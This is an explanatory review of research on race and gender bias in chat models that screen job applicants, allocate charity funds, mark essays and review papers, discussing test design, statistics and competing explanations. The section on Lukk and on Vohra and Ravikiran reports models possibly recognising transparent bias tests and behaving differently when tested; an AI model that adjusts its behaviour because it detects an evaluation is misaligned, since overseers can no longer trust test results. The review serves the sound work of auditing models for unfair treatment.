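A name only works as a cue if the judge connects it with a race or gender. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the records but that many people did not recognise as Black. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state each invented applicant's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90 per cent of the time.

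Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) warn in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* that names used to signal race may also suggest a person's education, income or citizenship. About 92 per cent of babies given the white names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61 per cent of girls and 67 per cent of boys given the Black names.

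Employers do not seem to have been reacting to class, because within each race, names with better-educated mothers did not receive more callbacks. Among the Black women's names, Aisha had the best-educated mothers and the lowest callback rate, 2.2 per cent, while Latonya had the least-educated mothers and a rate of 9.1 per cent. Each woman's name appeared on only about 200 résumés, so chance explains some of this difference, but Kline and colleagues also found no significant differences between names of the same race and sex. Both results concern human employers. A chat model has learned from far more text than any employer has read, and it might associate names with class more strongly.

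Name tests also leave out many people. Plenty of Black Americans have names that don't signal race, and a name test can't show how a model treats them when something else in the application reveals their race.

### Does the form of the question change the answer?

Tests of chat models have produced conflicting results on whether the models favour or penalise women and minorities. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, argued that the form of the question explains much of the conflict. He gave 14 models invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, under names that signalled one of four races and one of two genders. The models either rated a single appeal from 1 to 5, or compared several by ranking them or dividing $10,000 among them.

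When the models rated appeals one at a time, Black applicants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones, Hispanic applicants 0.06 higher and Asian applicants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked appeals, Asian applicants placed 0.067 places lower than white ones on average, and Hispanic applicants 0.044 lower, though the Hispanic result could be due to chance. Black applicants ranked no better or worse than white ones. These effects are small. A penalty of 0.067 places means losing about one place in every 15 rankings.

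Lukk also varied how obvious the comparison was. In transparent prompts, the appeals were identical except for the names, and the typical model split the money equally every time. In disguised prompts, each name came with a different story, and Lukk rotated the names so that race was unrelated to story quality overall. The typical model then split the money equally in only 2 per cent of the race comparisons, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

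Lukk suggests that models may recognise a transparent prompt as a bias test and behave better. He also accepts a simpler explanation, that an equal split is the right answer to identical appeals. Random variation may also account for some of the larger gap under disguise, because Lukk ignored the direction of each model's gap when averaging. Random variation therefore raises the average, and raises it more when the stories differ. A comparison between names of the same race would have shown how much of the $121 was noise.

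The choice between rating and ranking also cannot explain all the disagreement between earlier studies. Applicants were judged one at a time in four of the studies that Lukk lists as finding bias against women or minorities, and also in the study by Gaebler and colleagues, which found the opposite.

### A test of the tests

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. For each field, they combined each of 12 invented profiles with 40 names. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, or ranked four at a time, with ties allowed.

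The researchers planned 36 comparisons in advance. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men. Across 36 comparisons, an unbiased model would produce nearly two "significant" results on average by chance, so they used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard. It sorts the results by p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no bias, then compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 36, the next with twice that, and so on. None of the 36 differences met this standard.

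The models still showed some signs of bias. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants' in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending. Either result would have been significant if tested alone. The hiring gap is in the same direction as Lukk's result and about half the size, so a slight preference for Black applicants in ratings remains plausible. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the callback gap was only 0.2 points, and the true gap could easily be zero.

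#### Could the test have missed a real bias?

Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. The brackets show the range of values consistent with each estimate.

| Planted disparity | Estimated disparity |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.17) |
| 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
| 0.25 | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.25) |
| 0.50 | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.62) |

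The analysis reliably detected the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The dispute with Lukk is about effects roughly the size of the smaller ones.

They then added 600 hiring rankings per model to the original 150. With the extra data, the difference between Black and white applicants was 0.008 places, and they could rule out a penalty as large as the 0.067 places in Lukk's study. But Lukk found that penalty for Asian applicants and none for Black applicants, so the more precise result provides little evidence about the group Lukk found at a disadvantage. In lending and triage, the rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size for any group.

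Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's charity appeals on their five models. Both main effects were in the same direction as Lukk's, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The reversal could be specific to charity appeals, or to the way Lukk wrote them. It might also depend on ties, which Vohra and Ravikiran allowed, since a model forced to order identical applications has to choose arbitrarily.

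#### Do models recognise the test?

Vohra and Ravikiran used four kinds of ranking, including two in which all the applicants had the same race and gender. In a separate conversation, they showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. They sometimes offered a list of answers that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", and sometimes let the model answer in its own words.

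| What differed between the four applications | Rankings with all four tied | Called a bias test, from a list | Called a bias test, in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| A hobby or neighbourhood only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Race and quality | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality only | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models nearly always recognised the transparent race test. They also rated the applications equally in every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so their ties on the race test aren't evidence that they were hiding a racial preference. But they called the hobby and neighbourhood sets bias tests just as often, so it's impossible to tell whether they gave ties because they recognised a test or because the applications were equally good.

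The list of answers led models to label 74 per cent of the quality-only rankings as bias tests, though these contained no racial comparison. When models answered in their own words, they almost never described the disguised rankings as bias tests. Disguise therefore seems to work, and a tester who wants to know whether a model has noticed a test should ask without suggesting the answer.

#### Position and other accidents

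The order of the applications affected the rankings about as much as any demographic difference did. The candidate listed first ranked 0.11 places higher on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, though the gap between the two effects could be due to chance. If a tester always listed the white candidate first, the order effect would look like racial bias, and it would be larger than the penalty Lukk reported.

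Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. When they reworded the hiring instructions, one version appeared to score Black applicants 0.32 lower than white ones. But their schedule had happened to assign weaker applications to the Black names. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, against 3.39 for those with white names. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01.

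Their findings also have limits that more requests would not remove. They used only names to signal race and gender, and did not check how well each model inferred either from the names. The 12 profiles per field were synthetic. Four of the five models ran with reasoning switched off, although it is on in many systems in use. In a small follow-up with two models, switching it on reduced the advantage for Black applicants in hiring from 0.075 rating points to 0.009.

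### What a sound test needs

A tester should first decide how small a gap would matter, because this determines how many pairs the test needs. If a model's two decisions differ in one pair in ten, as in the invented case above, a test needs about 2,000 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point gap, and nearly 8,000 for a 1-point gap. The tester can then plant a gap of the chosen size in some of the results and check that the analysis finds it.

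The test should cover several formats, including the one the employer or school will use, since a model that gives even-handed ratings may still rank people unfairly. At least some comparisons should be disguised. When a model is given several candidates together, each group should appear equally often in every position and with every application.

The tester should also decide which comparisons to make before seeing any results, and correct for how many there are. Otherwise, someone who tries enough models, jobs and groups will eventually find a "significant" bias by chance.

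A finding of no significant bias should always be reported with the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected. With 200 pairs and the same rate of disagreement, that gap is about 6 points, roughly twice the one Bertrand and Mullainathan found among human employers.

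## Whom do chat models favour when they screen job candidates?

In most hiring tests, recent chat models either slightly favour women and Black candidates or show no overall preference. The gaps are usually a few percentage points or less. But some models favour men, and the same model can favour women for one job and men for another.

### Fourteen models, old and new

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, published by Gao, Jiang and Yan in June 2026, is the clearest comparison of older and newer models. The researchers took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, matching the mix of employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment. For each advertisement they invented four pairs of candidates, identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model had to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a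 candidate should get a phone interview. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so that the same input should always produce the same answer.

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023. In 953 pairs it advanced only the white-named candidate, and in 443 pairs only the Black-named one. The callback gap is therefore:

100 × (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 points

The model advanced 91 per cent of all candidates. It rejected roughly 10 per cent of the Black-named candidates and 8 per cent of the white-named ones, so Black-named candidates were about a quarter more likely to be rejected. Chance can't explain this 2-point gap (McNemar's statistic is about 186).

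None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. The researchers tested for gender bias by comparing men with women of the same race, using 48,048 pairs per model. Only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men.

| Model | Race favoured, in points | Gender favoured, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |
| GLM-5.1 | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |
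| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Black, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Black, 0.40 | No result |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Black, 0.37 | No clear gap |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women, 5.80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No clear gap | Women, 0.53 |
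| GPT-oss-120b | No clear gap | Women, 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

The racial gaps for Grok and Gemini and the gender gap for Gemma are weak results because they are no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of models.

Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white and male names, GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black and female names, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) had no clear gap by race or gender. Changing the name still changed GPT-5.4-mini's decision in 1,775 of the race pairs, or 7.4 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-5.4-mini's changes went each way about equally often (871 and 904), so they largely cancelled out. Perhaps the model favoured white names for some jobs and Black names for others, or reacted to particular names for reasons unrelated to race. Some of the changes could also be leftover randomness.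 Comparing two names of the same race would have helped to separate these possibilities.

GPT-oss-120b advanced 13 per cent of candidates in the race test but 45 per cent in the gender test, although the instructions were the same. The paper doesn't explain the gap, and something else may have differed between the two runs. A bigger weakness is that the case for a change between generations depends on a single old model.

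### Do other studies find the same reversal?

Gaebler and colleagues got a different result for the older models. They tested GPT-3.5 and seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, all released by early 2024, on the Texas teaching applications. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones, though Mistral's models showed smaller racial differences. GPT-3.5's preferences were about average for the group, and they persisted when the researchers reworded the request, left out the interview transcripts, or replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

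GPT-3.5 favoured white men in one study, and women and minorities in the other. The two teams may have used different versions, since OpenAI released several under that name. The tasks also differed a lot. Gao and colleagues asked for one word about a short profile, mostly for office jobs, while Gaebler and colleagues asked for a written summary and several ratings of a full application to teach. Two-thirds of the real applicants for the teaching jobs were women. An employer can't tell from a model's release date alone which groups it will favour.

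Most of the evidence suggests that newer models favour women and Black candidates. Wang and colleagues tested 29 models on 177 occupations. The post-trained models selected women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8 per cent more often than otherwise identical white ones. These are relative differences, so the gaps in percentage points are smaller. Every post-trained model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran, by contrast, found no significant gap in five recent models.

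The preference for women looks much larger when a model has to choose between two candidates. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. Each model then saw the same CVs with the names swapped. Across 70 professions and about 30,700 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time, and each of the 22 significantly favoured women. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9 per cent.

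The order of the CVs mattered even more, with the models choosing the first one 63.5 per cent of the time. This can't have caused the gender gap, because each CV had a man's name once and a woman's name once.

When the same models scored the CVs one at a time, women's advantage shrank to 0.09 standard deviations, and no individual model showed a significant difference. The CVs in each pair were similar in quality, so even a weak preference could decide a forced choice. Rozado's result is therefore compatible with the much smaller gaps in yes-or-no tests. An employer who asks a model to pick between two finalists should expect a gap closer to the one Rozado found.

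### More likely to be hired, but for less money

A model that prefers to hire women may still offer them lower pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven models three separate questions about 120 real résumés: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. The study appeared in April 2026, but its models, which include GPT-4 and Llama 2, date from 2023 and early 2024.

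Overall, the models were 14.46 per cent more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and they usually rated women as more qualified. Yet all of them except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women lower pay on average. The largest gap came from Mistral, which offered women 89 cents for each dollar it offered men for consulting jobs under one prompt. Across all fields, the gap was under 3 cents, compared with 16 cents in actual American pay at the time.

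The researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, so the lower pay wasn't a response to the model's own decision to hire. The models may have learned real salary patterns from their training text, and post-training may have changed their hiring decisions more than their pay offers, but the study didn't test this.

### Opposite gaps in different occupations

*Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS on 16 November 2026, tested how chat models write and screen résumés. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers used six models to write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, and assigned each candidate's gender at random. The average gender gap in screening scores was close to zero, but women did worse than men in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones.

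The score differences were small but could still decide who got an interview. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the study, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School puts the gap at about 2.7 per cent of the score in the most segregated occupations. Where fewer than 10 per cent of workers were women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower. The models also recommended paying women 1.6 per cent less on average, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000.

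Some of the bias came from the wording of the résumés. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the assigned gender from the résumé 81 per cent of the time. The study separated the effect of the wording from that of the screening, but an applicant who uses a chat model to write a résumé may face both.

Two other studies found a similar split. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) had one model score more than 14,000 invented CVs based on the Mexican labour market. Women applying to be truck drivers scored higher when the researchers presented them as men, and men applying to be nurses or primary teachers scored higher as women. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave several mid-sized open models 332,044 real job postings and asked whether to call back a man or an equally qualified woman. The models favoured women in occupations associated with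 women and men in male-dominated ones. Unlike the models in most recent tests, most of them favoured men overall, especially for better-paid jobs. Wang and colleagues instead found that women's advantage grew as wages rose.

Carrasco Farré argues that these opposite gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. They explain part of the contradiction, since a test that used only nursing jobs could give the opposite result to one that used only engineering jobs. But the models Rozado tested preferred women in all 70 professions, although the preference among carpenters was too small to be statistically significant. Occupation affected only the size of their preference, which was larger in professions with more women (a correlation of 0.48).

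These results could reflect both a general tilt towards women or men, which depends on the model and the form of the question, and a stereotype about who does which job. Women would then fall behind in male-dominated jobs only when the stereotype outweighed any tilt in their favour. Gao and colleagues didn't report results by occupation, so GPT-5.4-mini could show the same pattern even though they found no gender gap overall.

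Averages can also hide differences between groups of women and men. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites a 2025 study by An and colleagues that used more than 360,000 randomised résumés. Models such as GPT-4o gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. A test that reported only the overall racial gap would have missed much of this difference.

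### The wording of the advertisement

Kitahara and Yamaguchi's own experiment, from September 2026, varied both the job advertisement and the candidate's race. They wrote 20 pairs of advertisements, with the same job title for both versions in a pair. One version used inclusive language, such as a welcome to candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". Six small open models, acting as recruitment agents, scored how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate of a stated race.

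| Candidate | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

The change in wording cut the Black candidates' average lead over white ones from 1.29 points to 0.09. It reversed the gap in one model, Mistral, which scored non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones under the "cultural fit" wording. When the models played job seekers and rated their own interest, the average gap did reverse. Black personas were more interested than white ones in the inclusive advertisements (8.48 to 8.11) but less interested in the others (6.88 to 7.42).

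Gender showed a smaller shift of the same kind. Women scored slightly lower than men (6.72 to 6.85) when advertisements used words like "competitive" and "decisive", but higher (7.53 to 7.11) when advertisements used words like "collaborative" and "supportive". The job titles changed along with the words, but the drop in women's scores remained when the researchers hid the titles.

The models were recommending a job to a person, not a person to an employer, so these scores are not quite judgements of quality. Someone advising a Black job seeker might sensibly be wary of a company that wants recruits to mirror its existing culture. The models also had no information about the candidates except race or gender, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge that this probably made the effects larger than they would be with full CVs. Their result is a good reason to test a model with the employer's real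 advertisements, but it doesn't show how much the wording would change a real shortlist.

### Did post-training overcorrect?

A common explanation for the preference for women and minorities is that developers trained models not to discriminate against them, and the training went too far. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported "overdebiasing" in résumé scores. An article in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, suggests the same cause for Gaebler and colleagues' results. In Gao and colleagues' version of this explanation, better methods later brought models such as GPT-5.4-mini back to neutral.

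The best evidence on how post-training affects these preferences comes from Wang and colleagues' comparison of ten pairs of base and post-trained models. Post-training raised women's relative advantage from about 2.6 to 13.5 per cent, and Black candidates' advantage from about 1.9 to 10 per cent. It also increased the penalty against disabled candidates. The training data may explain the difference. Among the safety examples used to post-train OLMo 3, 34 per cent fewer argued for the equal standing of disabled people than for gender equality, and 40 per cent fewer than for racial equality. If such examples create the preference, groups with more of them should gain more, and broadly they did. But this compares only three groups and uses data from one model.

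Much of the fivefold increase in the demographic gaps could come from the models responding more strongly to every detail about a candidate after post-training. Before post-training, they hardly responded to anything in an application, including qualifications. Afterwards, they gave qualifications about 3.4 to 4.5 times as much weight.

Overcorrection also requires a base model that is biased against women or Black candidates. Wang and colleagues' base models already slightly favoured both groups on average, so post-training enlarged an existing preference. Two base models in Bone and colleagues' test did put Black applicants well behind, but post-training didn't overcorrect even those.

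The OpenAI sequence is even weaker evidence, because the three models differ in much more than their fairness training, and GPT-3.5-turbo had itself been through post-training. Gao and colleagues also argue that models that favour Black names tend to favour women's, which they take as evidence of a single mechanism. But across their 13 models with both results, the correlation is only 0.31, and without GPT-3.5-turbo it is close to zero (−0.07).

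Several other things could produce the same pattern. Newer models have learned from more recent text, which may include more about diversity in hiring. It also includes more discussion of experiments like Bertrand and Mullainathan's, whose names Gao and colleagues reused, so a newer model might recognise the test. Or a model might infer that someone from a disadvantaged group needed more ability to earn the same credentials. Wang and colleagues found some support for this last idea. The models they tested gave women and Black candidates more credit for the same skills, but penalised them more when the application listed no work experience, which a simple preference for these groups wouldn't explain.

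To test for overcorrection directly, researchers could start with a base model that favours white or male names. They would post-train one copy with the usual examples and ratings about discrimination and another with neutral material in their place, then give the base model and both copies the same name-swap test. If only the first copy came to favour Black or female names, and adding more of the discrimination material increased the effect, that would be strong evidence of overcorrection. If both copies changed this way, some other part of post-training would be responsible. Outside researchers should be able to run this test with OLMo 3's published data and intermediate versions. None of the studies above did so, and Rozado leaves the cause open.

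### Is a small tilt unfair?

Gao and colleagues think that bias in either direction is unacceptable. A screener that favours one group treats otherwise identical candidates unequally, and some lose an interview because of their names. Kitahara and Yamaguchi similarly point out that American rules on adverse impact may apply whichever group is disadvantaged. They also note that researchers disagree about whether favouring historically marginalised groups is a bias or a remedy.

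The argument for tolerating a small bias in screening is that equal treatment at that stage may still leave a candidate behind overall if people discriminate at the next. Wang and colleagues summarise past experiments in which Black applicants received 32 per cent fewer positive responses from human employers than equally qualified white ones. If such employers chose from a shortlist drawn up by a model with an 8 per cent preference for Black candidates, Black candidates would still end up about 26 per cent behind. The large companies in Kline and colleagues' experiment contacted about 8 per cent fewer Black applicants than white ones, so the same preference would cancel the disadvantage there almost exactly.

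This calculation overstates how much human discrimination the tilt can offset, because both human figures come from the first response to an application. If the model replaces the people who made that first decision, their discrimination is removed too, and the tilt can offset only bias in later interviews.

The tilt would also have to help people where they are at a disadvantage, but the evidence on gender suggests that it often doesn't. The models Rozado tested preferred women most in professions that already employ many women, and the PNAS study found that women were disfavoured where they were rarest. No one chooses the size of the tilt, either. An employer that switched from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4-mini would have dropped a 1.85-point preference for women without deciding to.

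## Do models rate the same writing differently depending on who wrote it?

Changing a writer's stated race or gender usually has little effect on the score a model gives their writing, but the model's written feedback seems to change more. The largest differences come from other things, such as how formal the prose is, where the author works and whether the author is labelled as educated. A model that ignores race and gender can still disadvantage some groups by responding to these cues.

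### Marks for school essays

Mishra (2023), in *BAIS*, describes an experiment in which Melissa Warr and two colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 to mark identical passages of student writing, changing only what they told it about the student's race, class background and school. When they stated the student's race, scores for Black and white students did not differ significantly, though mentioning race at all raised the scores. The difference was significant when they hinted at race without stating it.

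Tests on real essays are harder to interpret. The Hechinger Report describes a study in which two researchers at ETS, a large testing organisation, used the model behind ChatGPT to score more than 13,000 essays. The model penalised Asian American students more than other groups. But the groups had written different essays, so the model may have been responding to something in the writing.

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), Yang, Raković and colleagues tested whether a model can tell what kind of student wrote an essay, and whether that affects the mark it gives. They gave GPT-4o about 5,600 essays by American school students. It guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, and marked the essay from 1 to 6, each in a separate conversation.

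GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender for only 8 per cent of essays, and about 92 per cent of those guesses were right. Its marks showed almost no gender bias. It guessed the first language of nearly every writer, with an average accuracy of 82 per cent. But about 90 per cent of the students were native speakers, so always answering "native" would have been more accurate than GPT-4o on five of the six essay topics. On the sixth, where a quarter of the writers were non-native, GPT-4o was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for always answering "native".

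When GPT-4o had correctly guessed the writer's first language, its marks differed from the human marks by 0.21 points more for non-native writers than for native writers. When it had guessed wrongly or not at all, they differed by 0.04 points less for non-native writers. These figures show the size of the errors, but not whether the marks were too low.

GPT-4o guessed whether students were non-native and marked their essays in separate conversations, so the guess can't have caused its worse treatment of the students it recognised as non-native. The essays of non-native writers it identifies correctly probably have more obvious signs of a second language, and those signs may be what makes the essays harder to mark.

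### Marks for style

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of style directly. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote every answer in three ways meant to keep its content: with grammar errors, in informal language ("u gotta subtract 5 from both sides"), and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models marked all the versions from 1 to 10 and were instructed not to penalise grammar, style, informal language or non-standard English.

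Both models penalised all three in essays. The table shows the average number of points lost.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons was significant, with Qwen taking 0.40 points off mathematics answers for non-native phrasing. Style can influence essay marks more because essays require a broader judgement, whereas an answer to an equation is right or wrong however the student words it.

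These penalties are large, but they come from a small experiment. Turning an essay into slang may also weaken its argument, in which case some of the lost points were deserved. Every request included the instruction to ignore style, so the experiment shows that the instruction didn't eliminate the penalties, but not whether it reduced them.

### Feedback on the same essay

A model can give an essay the same mark but different comments depending on who it is told wrote it. In *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), Tan, Phalen and Demszky asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, for comments to help students revise 600 persuasive essays by 13- and 14-year-olds. They repeated each request with an added sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is female".

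Some words appeared significantly more often in comments for one label than for another. Comments to students labelled Black contained more words like "powerful", "experience" and "systemic", and fewer like "evidence", "claim" and "unclear". Comments to students labelled Hispanic focused more on correct English, as did comments to those labelled English language learners. Comments to students labelled female used more warm words ("love", "wonderful"), while those to students labelled male included more requests for detail and explanation. Overall, students with a minority or female label tended to get more praise and less usable criticism.

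Tan and colleagues also measured how concentrated these words were. For each label they took the 20 most distinctive words and calculated:

concentration = 100 × (distinctive words in the comments ÷ all words in the comments)

The count leaves out common words like "the" and words specific to the essay topic. Words distinctive of comments to Black students made up 1.0 per cent of comments when the request had no race label and 2.9 per cent when it described the student as Black. Labelling the student white also raised the figure, to 1.4 per cent, so part of the change came from mentioning race at all. The share of words distinctive of comments to girls rose much less, from 6.1 to 6.7 per cent.

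Some rise was inevitable, because the researchers had picked words that were more common with that label. The request also asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", which encouraged the models to use any information they had about the student. When the researchers gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Emily, the effects were smaller and less consistent. The effect will therefore probably be weaker when a teacher pastes in an essay with a name at the top than when software passes on the student's whole record.

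Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". Earlier experiments found that some teachers over-praise minority students and hold back criticism, partly for fear of seeming racist. Tan's explanation is plausible, but the study compared labels and didn't trace the comments back to the training text.

In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) studied only gender, using six models and 600 essays. In one experiment, they told the model that the essay came from John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school, or Alex at a mixed school. They converted each piece of feedback into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between the lists. The feedback for John and Emily differed significantly for GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or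 two DeepSeek models. The difference was small for GPT-5 mini (0.2 standard deviations) and very large for Llama (about 1.1).

The researchers read samples of the feedback because a difference in meaning isn't necessarily a difference in quality. Comments to John more often left decisions to him, with phrases like "you could", while comments to Emily were warmer but more directive. In GPT-4o mini's feedback, though, the measured gap in language that supports a student's independence was slight, at 28.0 such expressions per 100 words for boys and 27.1 for girls.

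In a second experiment, Du and colleagues swapped gendered words inside the essays, such as "he" for "she". Replacing male words with female ones changed the feedback from all six models, but the reverse had no clear effect. The swap changed the people described in the essay without adding information about its author, so the result concerns the subject of the writing more than the student. Neither Du and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues collected marks, so it is possible that marks would have shifted too.

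### Scholarly papers

Researchers increasingly use chat models to help review papers submitted to journals and conferences. In many fields, reviewers can see the author's name and institution. Two large tests changed only these details, and both found that the institution affected the models' ratings more than the author's gender did.

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) used 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them. Nine models rated each paper from 1 to 10, with invented authors at eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. In the table, a lead is the percentage of comparisons in which one version got the higher rating, minus the percentage in which the other did. The figures are for accepted papers, and in the gender comparison the author is at MIT.

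| Model | Lead for highly ranked university | Gender lead |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 17.8 points | Men, 2.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 12.9 | Women, 5.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.1 | Women, 2.2 |
| Mistral Small | 8.5 | Women, 1.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 4.1 | Men, 0.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 3.4 | Men, 1.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 2.8 | Women, 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.6 | Women, 0.2 |
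| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | Men, 1.4 |

Every model favoured the highly ranked universities, but some favoured men and others women. A model's gender preference could also change with the university. Ministral, for example, favoured women at MIT but men at the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. Other signs of status had a similar effect to university rank. All nine models tended to give higher ratings to an author with 100 publications at top venues than to one with none, and nearly all preferred a senior researcher to an undergraduate.

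Macharla Vasu and colleagues argue that the ratings hide a stronger bias. Where they could, they calculated a "soft" rating, which averages all the possible ratings r, weighted by the probability P(r) that the model gives each one:

soft rating = Σ r × P(r)

Ministral's ordinary ratings favoured the highly ranked university in 4.3 per cent of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 1.5 per cent. With soft ratings, the figures were 68.6 and 26.6 per cent. Both rose because soft ratings have decimal places and so rarely tie. If ties are left out, the highly ranked university won 74 per cent of the ordinary comparisons and 72 per cent of the soft ones. The soft ratings show that the preference was present in many papers where rounding concealed it, but not that it was stronger, because a win could be by a hundredth of a point.

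Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, measured the size of the effects on scores. GPT-4o mini acted as editor and reviewer for ten papers from the journal PNAS, which were attributed to 40 different names and to Harvard, Stanford and two much less prestigious public universities in the same states. The researchers first found that the model could identify who had really written six of the papers, so they reworded the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

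The less prestigious universities lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0 per cent and the reviewer's by 0.6 per cent. Having a female author lowered the editor's score by 0.2 per cent. Having a Black author lowered the editor's score by 0.2 per cent and the reviewer's by 0.3 per cent. Prestige had about five times the effect of gender or race on the editor's score, though all these effects are small. The reviewer recommended rejecting 6.7 per cent of papers overall, and a less prestigious university raised the rejection rate by about half a percentage point.

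Relative to men, women's scores from the reviewer were 0.6 per cent lower at the two less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, and their rate of recommended rejections was 1.6 percentage points higher. These differences between the two groups of universities were still statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, but the gender gap within either group was not.

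Howell and colleagues tested one model from 2024 on papers that a selective journal had already published. Prestige might matter more for borderline papers, where a slightly lower score could change the decision. In the ICLR test, QwQ 32B raised 21.4 per cent of the rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when they came from highly ranked universities, and 17.5 per cent when they came from lower-ranked ones.

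### Choosing between two texts

Developers often use one chat model to judge another's answers, usually by asking which of two texts is better. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six such judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, from the ELI5 collection, and 100 pairs of stories, from LitBench. After each pair, they added an invented label for each author, such as male and female, Black and white, or educated and uneducated. The judge picked the better text and gave a short reason. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

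They report two measures. Let F(a, b) be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first text when its author has label a and the other author has label b. The verdict shift rate, as their tables calculate it, is

verdict shift rate = 100 × [F(a, b) − F(b, a)]

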